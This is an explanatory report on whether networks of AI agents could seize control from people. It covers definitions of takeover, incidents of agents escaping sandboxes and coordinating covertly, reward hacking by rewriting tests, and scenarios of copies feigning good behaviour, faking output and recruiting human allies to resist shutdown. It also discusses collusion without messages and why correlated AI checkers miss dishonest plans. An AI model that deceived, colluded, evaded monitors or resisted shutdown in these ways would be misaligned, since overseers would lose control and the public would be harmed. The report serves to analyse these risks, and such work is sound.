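# Whether networked AI could take control from people, and what precautions follow

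## What networked AI is and what would count as a takeover

Networked AI means many AI agents that can affect one another through messages, shared files, markets or shared computer systems. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model chooses, such as running code or sending an email. The question of whether networks of agents could take control from people reached the general news in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a large group of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched", as Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack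 the internet*. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security firm, thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in operational terms.

This report has to address Dhamani's question before the evidence, because people use "takeover" to mean anything from a week of website outages to the end of human self-government.

### Agents and how they connect

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes in text and produces more of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines agents as requiring a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model writes the next step, and the surrounding software converts it into an action, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The software then feeds the result back to the model, which writes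 another step.

An agent that "plans" produces output that we would associate with planning if a person had written it. The word doesn't imply understanding or intent, and the same is true of "goal" and "choose." An agent can pursue a goal in this sense, and do damage along the way, without wanting anything.

Software is also easy to copy. A company that trains a model once can spread the cost over millions of running copies, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, so it makes little sense to consider one agent at a time. Two agents form a network when one's actions can change what the other does or knows, which can happen in four main ways.

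One is delegation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a lead agent reviewing the research on a subject. The agent splits up the question and sets other agents to work on the pieces in parallel. Coding products already work like this. A single company usually runs all the agents and can stop them together.

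Messages between agents with different owners are harder to govern because each owner controls only one end of the exchange. Reid and colleagues report that private users' agents have begun to act as "customers" of companies' automated services. A contract or a platform's terms may cover these exchanges, but on the open web there may be no rules.

Agents can also connect without addressing each other, by reading and writing the same documents, calendars, code or web pages. This connection is easy to overlook because nobody has to set it up on purpose. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

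In a market, agents can influence one another without even a shared document. When one agent sells, the price moves and other agents react to it. Hammond and colleagues note that groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets. Agents can also extend their reach beyond the network by hiring people. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) described marketplaces such as Rentahuman, which recruit people for work in the physical world that software cannot do.

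A swarm is a large group of agents that work in parallel and exchange information, with or without a leader. A swarm need not be hostile; a hundred agents fixing bugs in the same program are one, for example.

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. Many organisations had several agents but had not connected them, and the customer-facing systems that did combine several often had only one active at a time. However, these companies are cautious because they have reputations to protect and often regulators to satisfy. Their practices are a poor guide to what AI developers do, since developers run large groups of agents in their own tests, or to what private users do, since they can connect an agent to almost anything without compliance approval.

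### What would count as a takeover

A takeover happens when AI systems gain control over resources or decisions and people cannot take that control back. Whether an event qualifies depends on what the AI systems control, for how long, and whether people can reverse it.

An AI could control a computer without controlling what people do with it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting goals and achieving them, and gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook. By that standard, the owner of a hijacked router loses little control, because they still decide what to do and mostly manage to do it. A hijacked electricity grid leaves a whole region unable to get much done.

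Duration and reversibility are different, though some scales merge them. A hidden botnet may last for years and still disappear within days of its discovery. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places scenarios on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It estimates both from economic loss, using the same figure for each, so its chart cannot separate short, ruinous events from long, quiet ones.

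Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether it must be hard to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues note that this arguably covers past incidents, such as a coding agent wiping a company's database against explicit instructions. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for situations in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The stricter definition suits the word "takeover" better, because under the looser one takeovers have already happened and the word is no longer useful.

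Five outcomes that come up in the debate differ on these tests as follows.

| Outcome | What the AI systems control | For how long | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly outage | Nothing; services stop | Hours to weeks | Yes, by repair |
| Botnet that defenders clean up | Hijacked devices | Until defenders disable it | Yes |
| Persistent botnet | Hijacked devices, perhaps a great many | Months or years, despite efforts at removal | Perhaps, at high cost |
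| Lasting control of infrastructure | Power, water, transport or finance | Indefinitely | No, or only at ruinous cost |
| Gradual loss of control | Economic and political decisions | Indefinitely, with no clear beginning | Any single step, yes; all of them together, perhaps not |

The table includes the outage because damage and control are easy to confuse. In 2024 a faulty software update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, but no one gained control of anything (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). A similar failure caused by AI agents would be a disaster, but it would not be a takeover.

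Ordinary botnets can control millions of devices without taking control of their owners' lives. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that American, German and Canadian authorities acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The criminals behind them rented out the devices for attacks on websites, but the cameras could still monitor their owners' homes in the meantime.

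Amodei's persistent botnet is hard to classify. Agents that held a large share of the world's computers and survived every attempt at removal would pass the test of duration. The botnet would become a takeover once the computers they held let them decide things for people, for example by withholding electricity or moving money, and nobody could remove them. The damage figure in Amodei's essay, hundreds of billions of dollars, measures harm rather than control. Researchers often use "takeover" to mean something larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "AI takeover" to mean that systems with goals contrary to human interests wholly disempower the people trying to control them. Someone can consistently think a persistent botnet likely and a takeover in that sense very unlikely.

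Gradual loss of control, listed last in the table, is a different kind of problem from a botnet. People lose influence step by step as connected AI systems take over economic and political work, and no break-in is needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the end state to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and describes it as the result of many modest decisions that each seemed sensible because they saved time or money. People could undo any one of these decisions, but they may not be able to undo them all without wrecking an economy that has come to depend on the AI systems.

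### Three causes that the debate mixes up

The table classifies outcomes but does not cover their causes. Much of the disagreement over "rogue AI" comes from treating different causes as the same.

People can direct agents to do harm. Sabin reports that in September 2026 researchers at Google and Anthropic described hackers, some working for governments and some for money, who used swarms of agents to automate their attacks. These agents do what their operators intend, so the danger comes from the operators' aims and from how much more they can now do to achieve them.

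An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Ordinary training can cause this. Developers let a model attempt tasks, score the results automatically, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can get a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

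An agent can do what it was trained to do and still be misaligned, because misalignment is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do", which is a common objection to talk of rogue agents. That may well be right, but Misra's stronger point was about the sandboxes, whose security Misra called extremely lax. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching the outside world, so that developers can let it try risky things, including hacking, without hurting anyone. Sandboxes often have openings because agents need outside software and data to do useful work.

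In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment from control because a system that does not share its developers' aims might still stay under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough. That control may not last. An escape therefore usually has two explanations, an unintended aim and a failed safety measure, so people who blame negligence are not contradicting people who blame misalignment.

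The remaining cause is interaction between agents, which can go wrong even when each agent works as intended. Two agents that faithfully serve owners with opposed interests can enter a conflict that hurts both owners, which is why Hammond and colleagues hold that aligning every single agent would not be enough. Agents with the same goal can also get in each other's way, and agents can cooperate where people need them to compete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that errors can grow as they pass from agent to agent, and that people have fewer chances to step in than they have with AI that does not act on its own. If many agents run on the same model, one flaw can cause a correlated failure, in which they all fail in the same way at once. Reid and colleagues see no parallel to that in a workforce of people, who think independently. As of February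 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems, but connected systems were uncommon then, so the lack of cases is weak reassurance.

A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Closing a criminal's account won't stop an agent from gaming its score, and training each agent better won't help when interactions between well-behaved agents go wrong. The causes can also combine, for example if a person releases a swarm of agents to steal money and the swarm goes on to attack something the person never mentioned. People could gradually lose control through interactions between agents alone, even if every agent did what its owner asked.

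### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments rest on premises about what agents pursue and what they can do. These arguments can show that a takeover would follow if the premises were true, but observation is needed to find out whether they are.

Computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help), botnets and market crashes provide solid evidence of how real networks fail and recover. They are a weaker guide to how an attacker that can change its plan partway through would behave, because the programs involved mostly followed fixed instructions.

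Laboratory experiments test actual agents under conditions that researchers choose and can repeat. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it was meant to measure, covered the full range of the ability in question, and produced findings that would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They also doubt that responsible researchers could ever run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. The two studies they reviewed on whether AI systems can set up working copies of themselves on other computers pointed in opposite directions. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025, well behind current systems, and it leaves out gradual loss of control.

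Recorded incidents are more realistic than experiments, but they have no comparison group, and the company whose agents misbehaved often holds the logs. Forecasts can cover systems that do not exist yet, but they are judgements, however well informed, and some of the forecasters run AI companies.

Governments and companies have to decide on precautions before these questions are settled. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dilemma is milder for outages and ordinary botnets, since people can recover from those and learn from them. After lasting control of infrastructure or gradual loss of control, there may be no second attempt, which is a reason to require less proof before guarding against these outcomes.

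## The argument that connected agents could seize control

The argument is that many connected agents, each of roughly human ability or less, could together seize control that people could not get back. It does not require one system far more intelligent than people. It has five premises.

1. Agents have access to valuable systems, such as company servers, bank accounts or power networks.
2. Many agents share a goal that conflicts with what people want, or adopt one from each other.
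3. They coordinate without people noticing in time.
4. By working together they gain resources, such as money, computers or human helpers.
5. They survive people's attempts to shut them down.

All five premises have to be true of the same agents at the same time. Someone who gave each premise a 50% chance and treated them as unrelated would put the conclusion at about 3%. That is probably too low given those odds, because the premises are related. Agents with a common goal can coordinate more easily, agents with money and computers are harder to shut down, and a more capable model helps with almost everything on the list. Still, people could prevent a takeover by making just one of the premises false.

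Agents lack the necessary access if they can only read data, or if a person has to approve each payment or command and actually checks it. Access is the item on the list that people control most directly, but they also have commercial reasons to grant it. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues reported that groups of AI agents were already recommending actions to commanders in battle, and expected energy and transport networks to start using them too.

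Agents do not share a goal if each one sticks to the task its owner set and stops when the task is done. Even copies of one model can have opposing tasks, such as negotiating for different clients. A shared goal at people's expense could come from a flaw that training left in every copy, a message that spreads between agents, or a person who gives every agent the same harmful instruction.

People would discover coordination between agents if they read and understood the agents' messages, or if a single agent revealed it. Agents can open a communication channel that their developers did not plan, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, but it is less clear how long they could hide one from people looking for it.

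Agents gain nothing by working together if the job does not divide into parts, or if the obstacle is something like a six-month wait for computer chips. They also do not survive a shutdown if people can find the machines they run on and turn them off faster than the agents can move to others. Whether people can do this depends partly on how many machines are powerful enough to run the agents.

*AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, a scenario on TakeoverBench, a website about dangerous AI abilities, treats such a takeover as possible once AI systems have those abilities. That may be so, but agents with those abilities might not share a goal.

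### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs could seize control through their numbers. He assumed only that each AI could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence, an AI able to outwit everyone.

Karnofsky estimated the number of copies by assuming that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 calculations and running it would take 10^14 calculations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computing power used to train the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number of copies equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the personnel of the US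 armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to fit more copies onto each machine.

The inputs are rough, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If a copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be about 30 million. What the copies would be doing matters more, since they would start out on their developer's hardware, working on their developer's tasks.

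People could switch that hardware off, but Karnofsky describes in an appendix how the copies might prevent this. They would mostly behave well until a revolt had a real chance of succeeding. Meanwhile, they would look for property that was safe from shutdown. Human allies, won over by money, promises or blackmail, could rent servers in their own names. The copies could also fake their output so that a company believed its servers were doing ordinary work. Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped copy would then find plenty of hardware and few competitors for it.

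Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one actor could overpower the rest. He replies that this "balance of power" is no help if the AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate with each other. That is true, but he openly assumes the points in dispute. He sets aside whether AI systems would attack, asks the reader to suppose that they coordinate "for some weird reason", and suggests in a footnote that they could email each other. The essay therefore supports the premises about resources and survival, provided the premises about goals and coordination are true.

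The waiting strategy also has a weakness, because hundreds of millions of copies would have to keep quiet, and Karnofsky expects that some would not. He supposes that people would see scattered incidents and keep using AI, much as governments have missed the signs of revolutions. But unlike a government facing rebels, a developer that catches one copy misbehaving can study it and retrain the model behind all the others.

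### What numbers add to a search

Large numbers can help agents well before there are millions of them. In an invented example, 1,200 agents look for a flaw in a company's software, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of finding it. Each agent has a 99.9% chance of missing the flaw, so the chance that they all miss it is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%. There is therefore about a 70% chance that at least one agent finds it.

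In this simple version, sharing a file does not make the agents more likely to find the flaw, but it lets all 1,200 use it almost at once. Without communication, only the one or two agents that found it could use it.

The 70% chance depends on the agents trying different things. If all the copies try exactly the same thing, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 0.1%. The average number of finders is 1.2 in both cases, but with identical attempts, all the copies succeed together in one search out of 1,000, on average, and none succeed in the rest.

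Real agents fall somewhere in between. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, warns that when many people consult the same few AI models, the number of independent viewpoints can shrink to roughly the number of models, about three to five. The chance of finding the flaw would be 0.5% if 1,200 agents amounted to five independent searchers, and about 10% if they amounted to 100. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which programs written by one model varied less than the programs it had learned from, even when researchers increased the randomness of its output.

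A swarm can avoid much of this duplication by dividing the work. A lead agent can send each of the others to a different part of the software, and agents that read each other's notes can skip whatever has already failed. Communication therefore raises the chance of finding a flaw, because it makes the attempts less alike. Defenders can run the same search on their own software with the same odds, but they also have to write a fix and get everyone to install it.

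### General ability from narrower agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on Karnofsky's assumption that each AI copy matches a person in ability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Its "patchwork" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that can together perform all these tasks, though none of the agents is general on its own.

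Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group could produce. Agent A takes the request and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C pulls revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and agent A combines the results.

Cost would drive the growth of such networks. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies buy cheaper specialists and need ways to connect them. Shared protocols (common rules for exchanging messages and using tools) let agents find each other and pass on work. Tomašev and colleagues expect that if connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. If the cost falls to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than its safety measures. A better program for handing out tasks might also suddenly give the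 group new abilities, without any change to the individual agents.

People might not notice when this happened. A developer can test a single model before release, but a patchwork of agents is never released, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues that every agent might pass its own audit while the group had abilities that no audit had measured.

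The hypothesis describes what a group of agents can do, but not what it would do. In the example of the financial report, the agents act because somebody asked for the report. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most single models could manage only software tasks of less than three hours. Single models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. General ability may therefore not require a patchwork of agents, but the gap in auditing remains because a group of general agents can also do things that one agent cannot.

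### How agents could come to act against people

Neither argument explains why agents would turn against people together. Hammond and colleagues come closer, with a taxonomy of how groups of agents go wrong. It sorts failures into three modes by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to work together. In conflict, agents with partly different objectives reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing software in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

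A takeover by many agents would be an extreme case of collusion, and miscoordination would make it harder. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion could get worse. If they are right, poor coordination between agents will protect people less with each new generation of models.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. Network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency matter most here, because they could give agents a common goal that nobody chose. The other four are information asymmetries, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, and multi-agent security. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another does not. Destabilising dynamics are runaway feedback loops between agents that keep adapting to each other. Commitment and trust problems occur when agents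 can't make believable promises, or when they can make credible threats. Multi-agent security concerns the new methods of attack and new vulnerabilities that large groups of agents create.

Network effects are changes in a whole group that come from how its members are connected. Agents make networks larger, faster and more densely connected, which helps harmful instructions spread. In one experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image spread such instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, 20 steps would reach a million. This is the clearest way agents could adopt a goal from each other.

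The connections between agents can also change. Agents answer faster and cost less than people, so they may come to deal mainly with each other and end up in a more central position than anyone intended. A developer's update could also accidentally connect a vast number of agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that gradual changes of this kind can abruptly change how the whole network behaves.

Selection pressures, including training and customers' and developers' choices of which models to keep, determine which kinds of behaviour last. Agents rewarded for beating rivals, rather than for doing a job well, may become more aggressive or deceptive. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which groups of agents played a repeated game that tempted each player to be selfish, and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about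 80–90% of the time throughout. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those on Google's Gemini were often below 60%. Cooperation was the good outcome in that game, but collusion would also require agents to be disposed to cooperate with each other.

Selection can also protect people. A company that catches an agent stealing data will probably stop using it or retrain it. But if the company misses most thefts, it will keep the agents that are best at hiding them.

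Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. Separate AI tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and working out how to make them could together design dangerous chemicals. Goals are harder to define than abilities. Hammond and colleagues say that a group has a goal only when describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. They imagine a social network where some moderation programs are built to increase engagement and others to filter out unpopular posts, and together they shift users' politics. They also suggest that agents that rely on one another to finish their work might, as a group, act to keep each other running. The premise about surviving shutdown would then be true even if no single agent resisted.

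When they wrote in February 2025, there was very little evidence for emergent agency. They knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, let alone one that posed an obvious risk, and emergent agency was their only risk factor without a case study.

### What coordination costs

Hammond and colleagues also showed in an experiment how easily coordination breaks down. They trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. The two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the extra training. This suggests that copies of the same model can stop working well together once their owners specialise them.

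Messages also degrade with retelling, so a plan passed from agent to agent could lose its details. In another of their tests, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then answered factual questions about the results. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. But these models are several generations old, and agents that all read the original plan in a shared file would avoid the problem.

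Agents that truly share a goal can coordinate with little effort. One announces what it will do and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can exchange data very quickly, and that one coordinating agent could deal with all the others directly, without the layers of managers a human organisation needs.

Conspiring is much harder for agents with different owners. An agent invited to join a plot cannot easily tell whether the invitation comes from another agent or from an investigator posing as one. Unlike human conspirators, agents could in theory read each other's code to check what the other side will do, though Hammond and colleagues note that this idea had not found any practical application. If it ever does, companies could use the same methods to inspect their own agents. Trust between agents and human oversight of agents are therefore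 partly the same technical problem, and it would be surprising if agents solved it and people got no benefit at all.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The engineer K. Eric Drexler goes further and argues that people can design systems in which AIs rarely gain from colluding. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than as one mind with its own aims. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, in Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, applies that idea to the fear that "the AIs" will join forces. In the design it describes, some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose between the plans, specialised agents carry out one limited step at a time, and separate systems monitor the work.

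No single system in this arrangement has to be trustworthy, because one critic can be enough to expose a deception. The same arithmetic as in the software search now helps the defenders. Suppose, again as an invented example, that nine critics each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a dishonest plan. The chance that at least one does so is about 96%.

Drexler lists the conditions that make collusion easy or hard. The table's last column extends them to a swarm of copies of one model.

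| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | For a swarm of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few need to take part | Many need to take part | Harder |
| Defectors | The plan survives a few | One can ruin it | Depends on the plan |
| Similarity | Agents share a history and objectives | Agents differ or have opposed objectives | Easier |
| Communication | Any agent can reach any other | Messages can take only a few routes | Easier in a shared workspace |
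| Decisions | Agents decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and is hard to observe | Easier on long tasks |
| Common knowledge | Every agent knows that these conditions hold | Agents lack that knowledge | Unclear |

An attack on a company might need only a few dozen agents out of a thousand, so it could go ahead even if the rest refused. Keeping the preparations secret is much harder, because a single agent that tells someone can end the plan.

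Drexler's critics reply that if twenty systems are far more intelligent than their designers, and would all do better by cooperating, then the designers should not expect to prevent them from doing so. This argument is somewhat persuasive for systems that are far more capable than their overseers, since people cannot list every strategy such systems might find. It is less persuasive for agents near human level, which make mistakes and leave evidence. The critics also assume that the agents would side with each other, but an agent whose goals differ from the others' might do better by siding with people.

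Drexler's argument is also hard to apply in practice, because it describes how people could build such systems, while most networks of agents grow without a designer. It deals mainly with systems that answer questions, work from fixed models and keep no memory of earlier decisions. Today's agents often work through long tasks in shared files, which makes collusion easier, and people set them up that way because it is useful. Hammond and colleagues also found very few studies of whether safety schemes that set AI systems against each other still work when the systems collude.

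### Copies as checkers

Drexler's scheme depends on diversity, and copies of one model are not diverse. If training left a flaw in the model, the agent, its critics and its monitor all share it. Copies may also be able to cooperate without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues describe the reasoning for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so it should cooperate. Monitoring the agents' messages would not reveal this collusion, because there would be no messages.

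Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

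Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what this means for checking. They looked at "false agreement", in which two models both accept the same false claim and so neither raises an objection. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

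The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from making similar mistakes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model also made every mistake the better one made, the figure would be 5%, ten times as high.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose trained parameters are public, using each model's internal activity to estimate which claims it accepted as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' activity it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. If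 the nine critics in the invented example were equivalent to only two independent ones, their chance of exposing the dishonest plan would fall from 96% to 51%.

The models made the same mistakes without colluding to protect one another, but a checker that misses a dishonest plan by accident still lets it through. The same similarity would hurt a swarm searching for flaws, as when 1,200 agents all try the same thing, but a swarm can divide up its search, while a second checker usually has to judge the same plan as the first. Companies that rely on AI checkers would therefore benefit from considering more than which company supplies them. In the formula, a more accurate checker lowers both terms if the correlation stays the same. Drexler's proposals also give the checker different information and an objective that rewards finding fault, which a change of supplier does not.

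## The argument that control could be lost without an attack

The argument that AI agents could coordinate a takeover assumes that they would share a goal and hide their plans, and those are its least certain premises. Another argument, which needs neither premise, is that people could lose control while every AI system does roughly what its owner asked, as long as the owners compete and each gains by handing over a little more control. The people who relied on the systems would resist a shutdown, even if the systems did not.

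### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this argument through a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and companies in nearly every industry adopt it.

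Each company has a good reason to automate its management. Automated companies finish work sooner, handle more deals and negotiate more inventively, so a company that keeps its managers falls behind. The owners face a prisoner's dilemma with thousands of players. All of them might prefer a slower pace, but an owner who slows down alone loses customers to rivals and changes little else.

The automated companies then trade more and more with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a "production web" that can run without outside input. One company in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management program. Within a few years most of the human workers have left, with generous retirement packages.

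People are still well off at this point because the web sells them plentiful goods at very low prices, but the companies no longer need their labour. The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they would have audited. Courts can do little because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are doing very well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the web supplies their basic needs and its facilities are well defended. The companies can now keep producing without having to please anyone. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

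In another version of the story, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries do the same or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The ending stays the same whichever company or program takes each step, because competition drives the story. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Closing or correcting a single AI company would likewise leave the others under pressure to compete, so Critch wants to reduce that pressure as well as make each system safer.

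The story explains why companies automate, but it explains much less well why they stop serving their owners. Competition can force a company to produce efficiently and reinvest much of its profit, but it doesn't determine who gets the rest. Management software that served the shareholders would spend some of the proceeds on keeping them alive. Critch's partial answer is that the programs' true objectives are whatever early training happened to instil. But such programs are misaligned, so the story is not purely about well-behaved systems.

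A board could also give up control through its own decisions. If regular consultations slow the company down, the board can order the software to stop consulting it, and the software obeys. The software then makes more and more choices that the board would have rejected if consulted.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, they argue, because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without people. Whoever runs them therefore has a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering,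 and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

In the economy, the dependence works through wages. When the paper was written, pay for work had made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%. Most people have money to buy things like coffee because someone needs their work. If AI systems did the work instead, the money would go elsewhere and production would follow it.

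States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that treats people badly enough risks a revolt. AI could take over much of the policing, fighting and administration, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The precedent is imperfect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work. Institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them, but no country has tested this with nearly its whole population out of work.

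The argument about culture is more speculative. Until recently, ideas needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an erratic, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the case shows that models can influence one another through public text without anyone planning it.

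Using one of these institutions to keep another in check can move the problem instead of solving it, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If AI took people's jobs, for example, voters could have the state tax AI companies and share out the money. That would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them, and the companies could use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax.

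The loss could be hard to notice because it can happen while people get richer. Suppose, as an invented example, that people run half of an economy and the other half is automated. The human-run half grows by 3% a year and the automated half by 10%. After 40 years the human-run half has more than tripled, but its share of the economy has fallen from 50% to about 7%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy's measured output is high.

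### A network that is too costly to switch off

In principle, people can always stop using a technology, so the argument depends on how much they would lose by stopping. In *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023) imagine thousands of specialised agents that take orders, do accounts and give legal advice for small businesses. "Router" agents pass each job to a suitable specialist, and marketplaces give it to the cheapest bidder. No single company runs the network, so it has no central off switch.

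The scenario begins when developers connect a self-improving agent to the network and it copies itself to other people's servers. Operators cut off access to the large models and shut down smaller ones. These shutdowns, and the agents' fight over the remaining computers, cause online services to fail, supply chains to collapse and supermarkets to run out of food. One of the agents then offers to restore everything. Desperate people accept, services return, and the agent ends up with effective control of most technical infrastructure.

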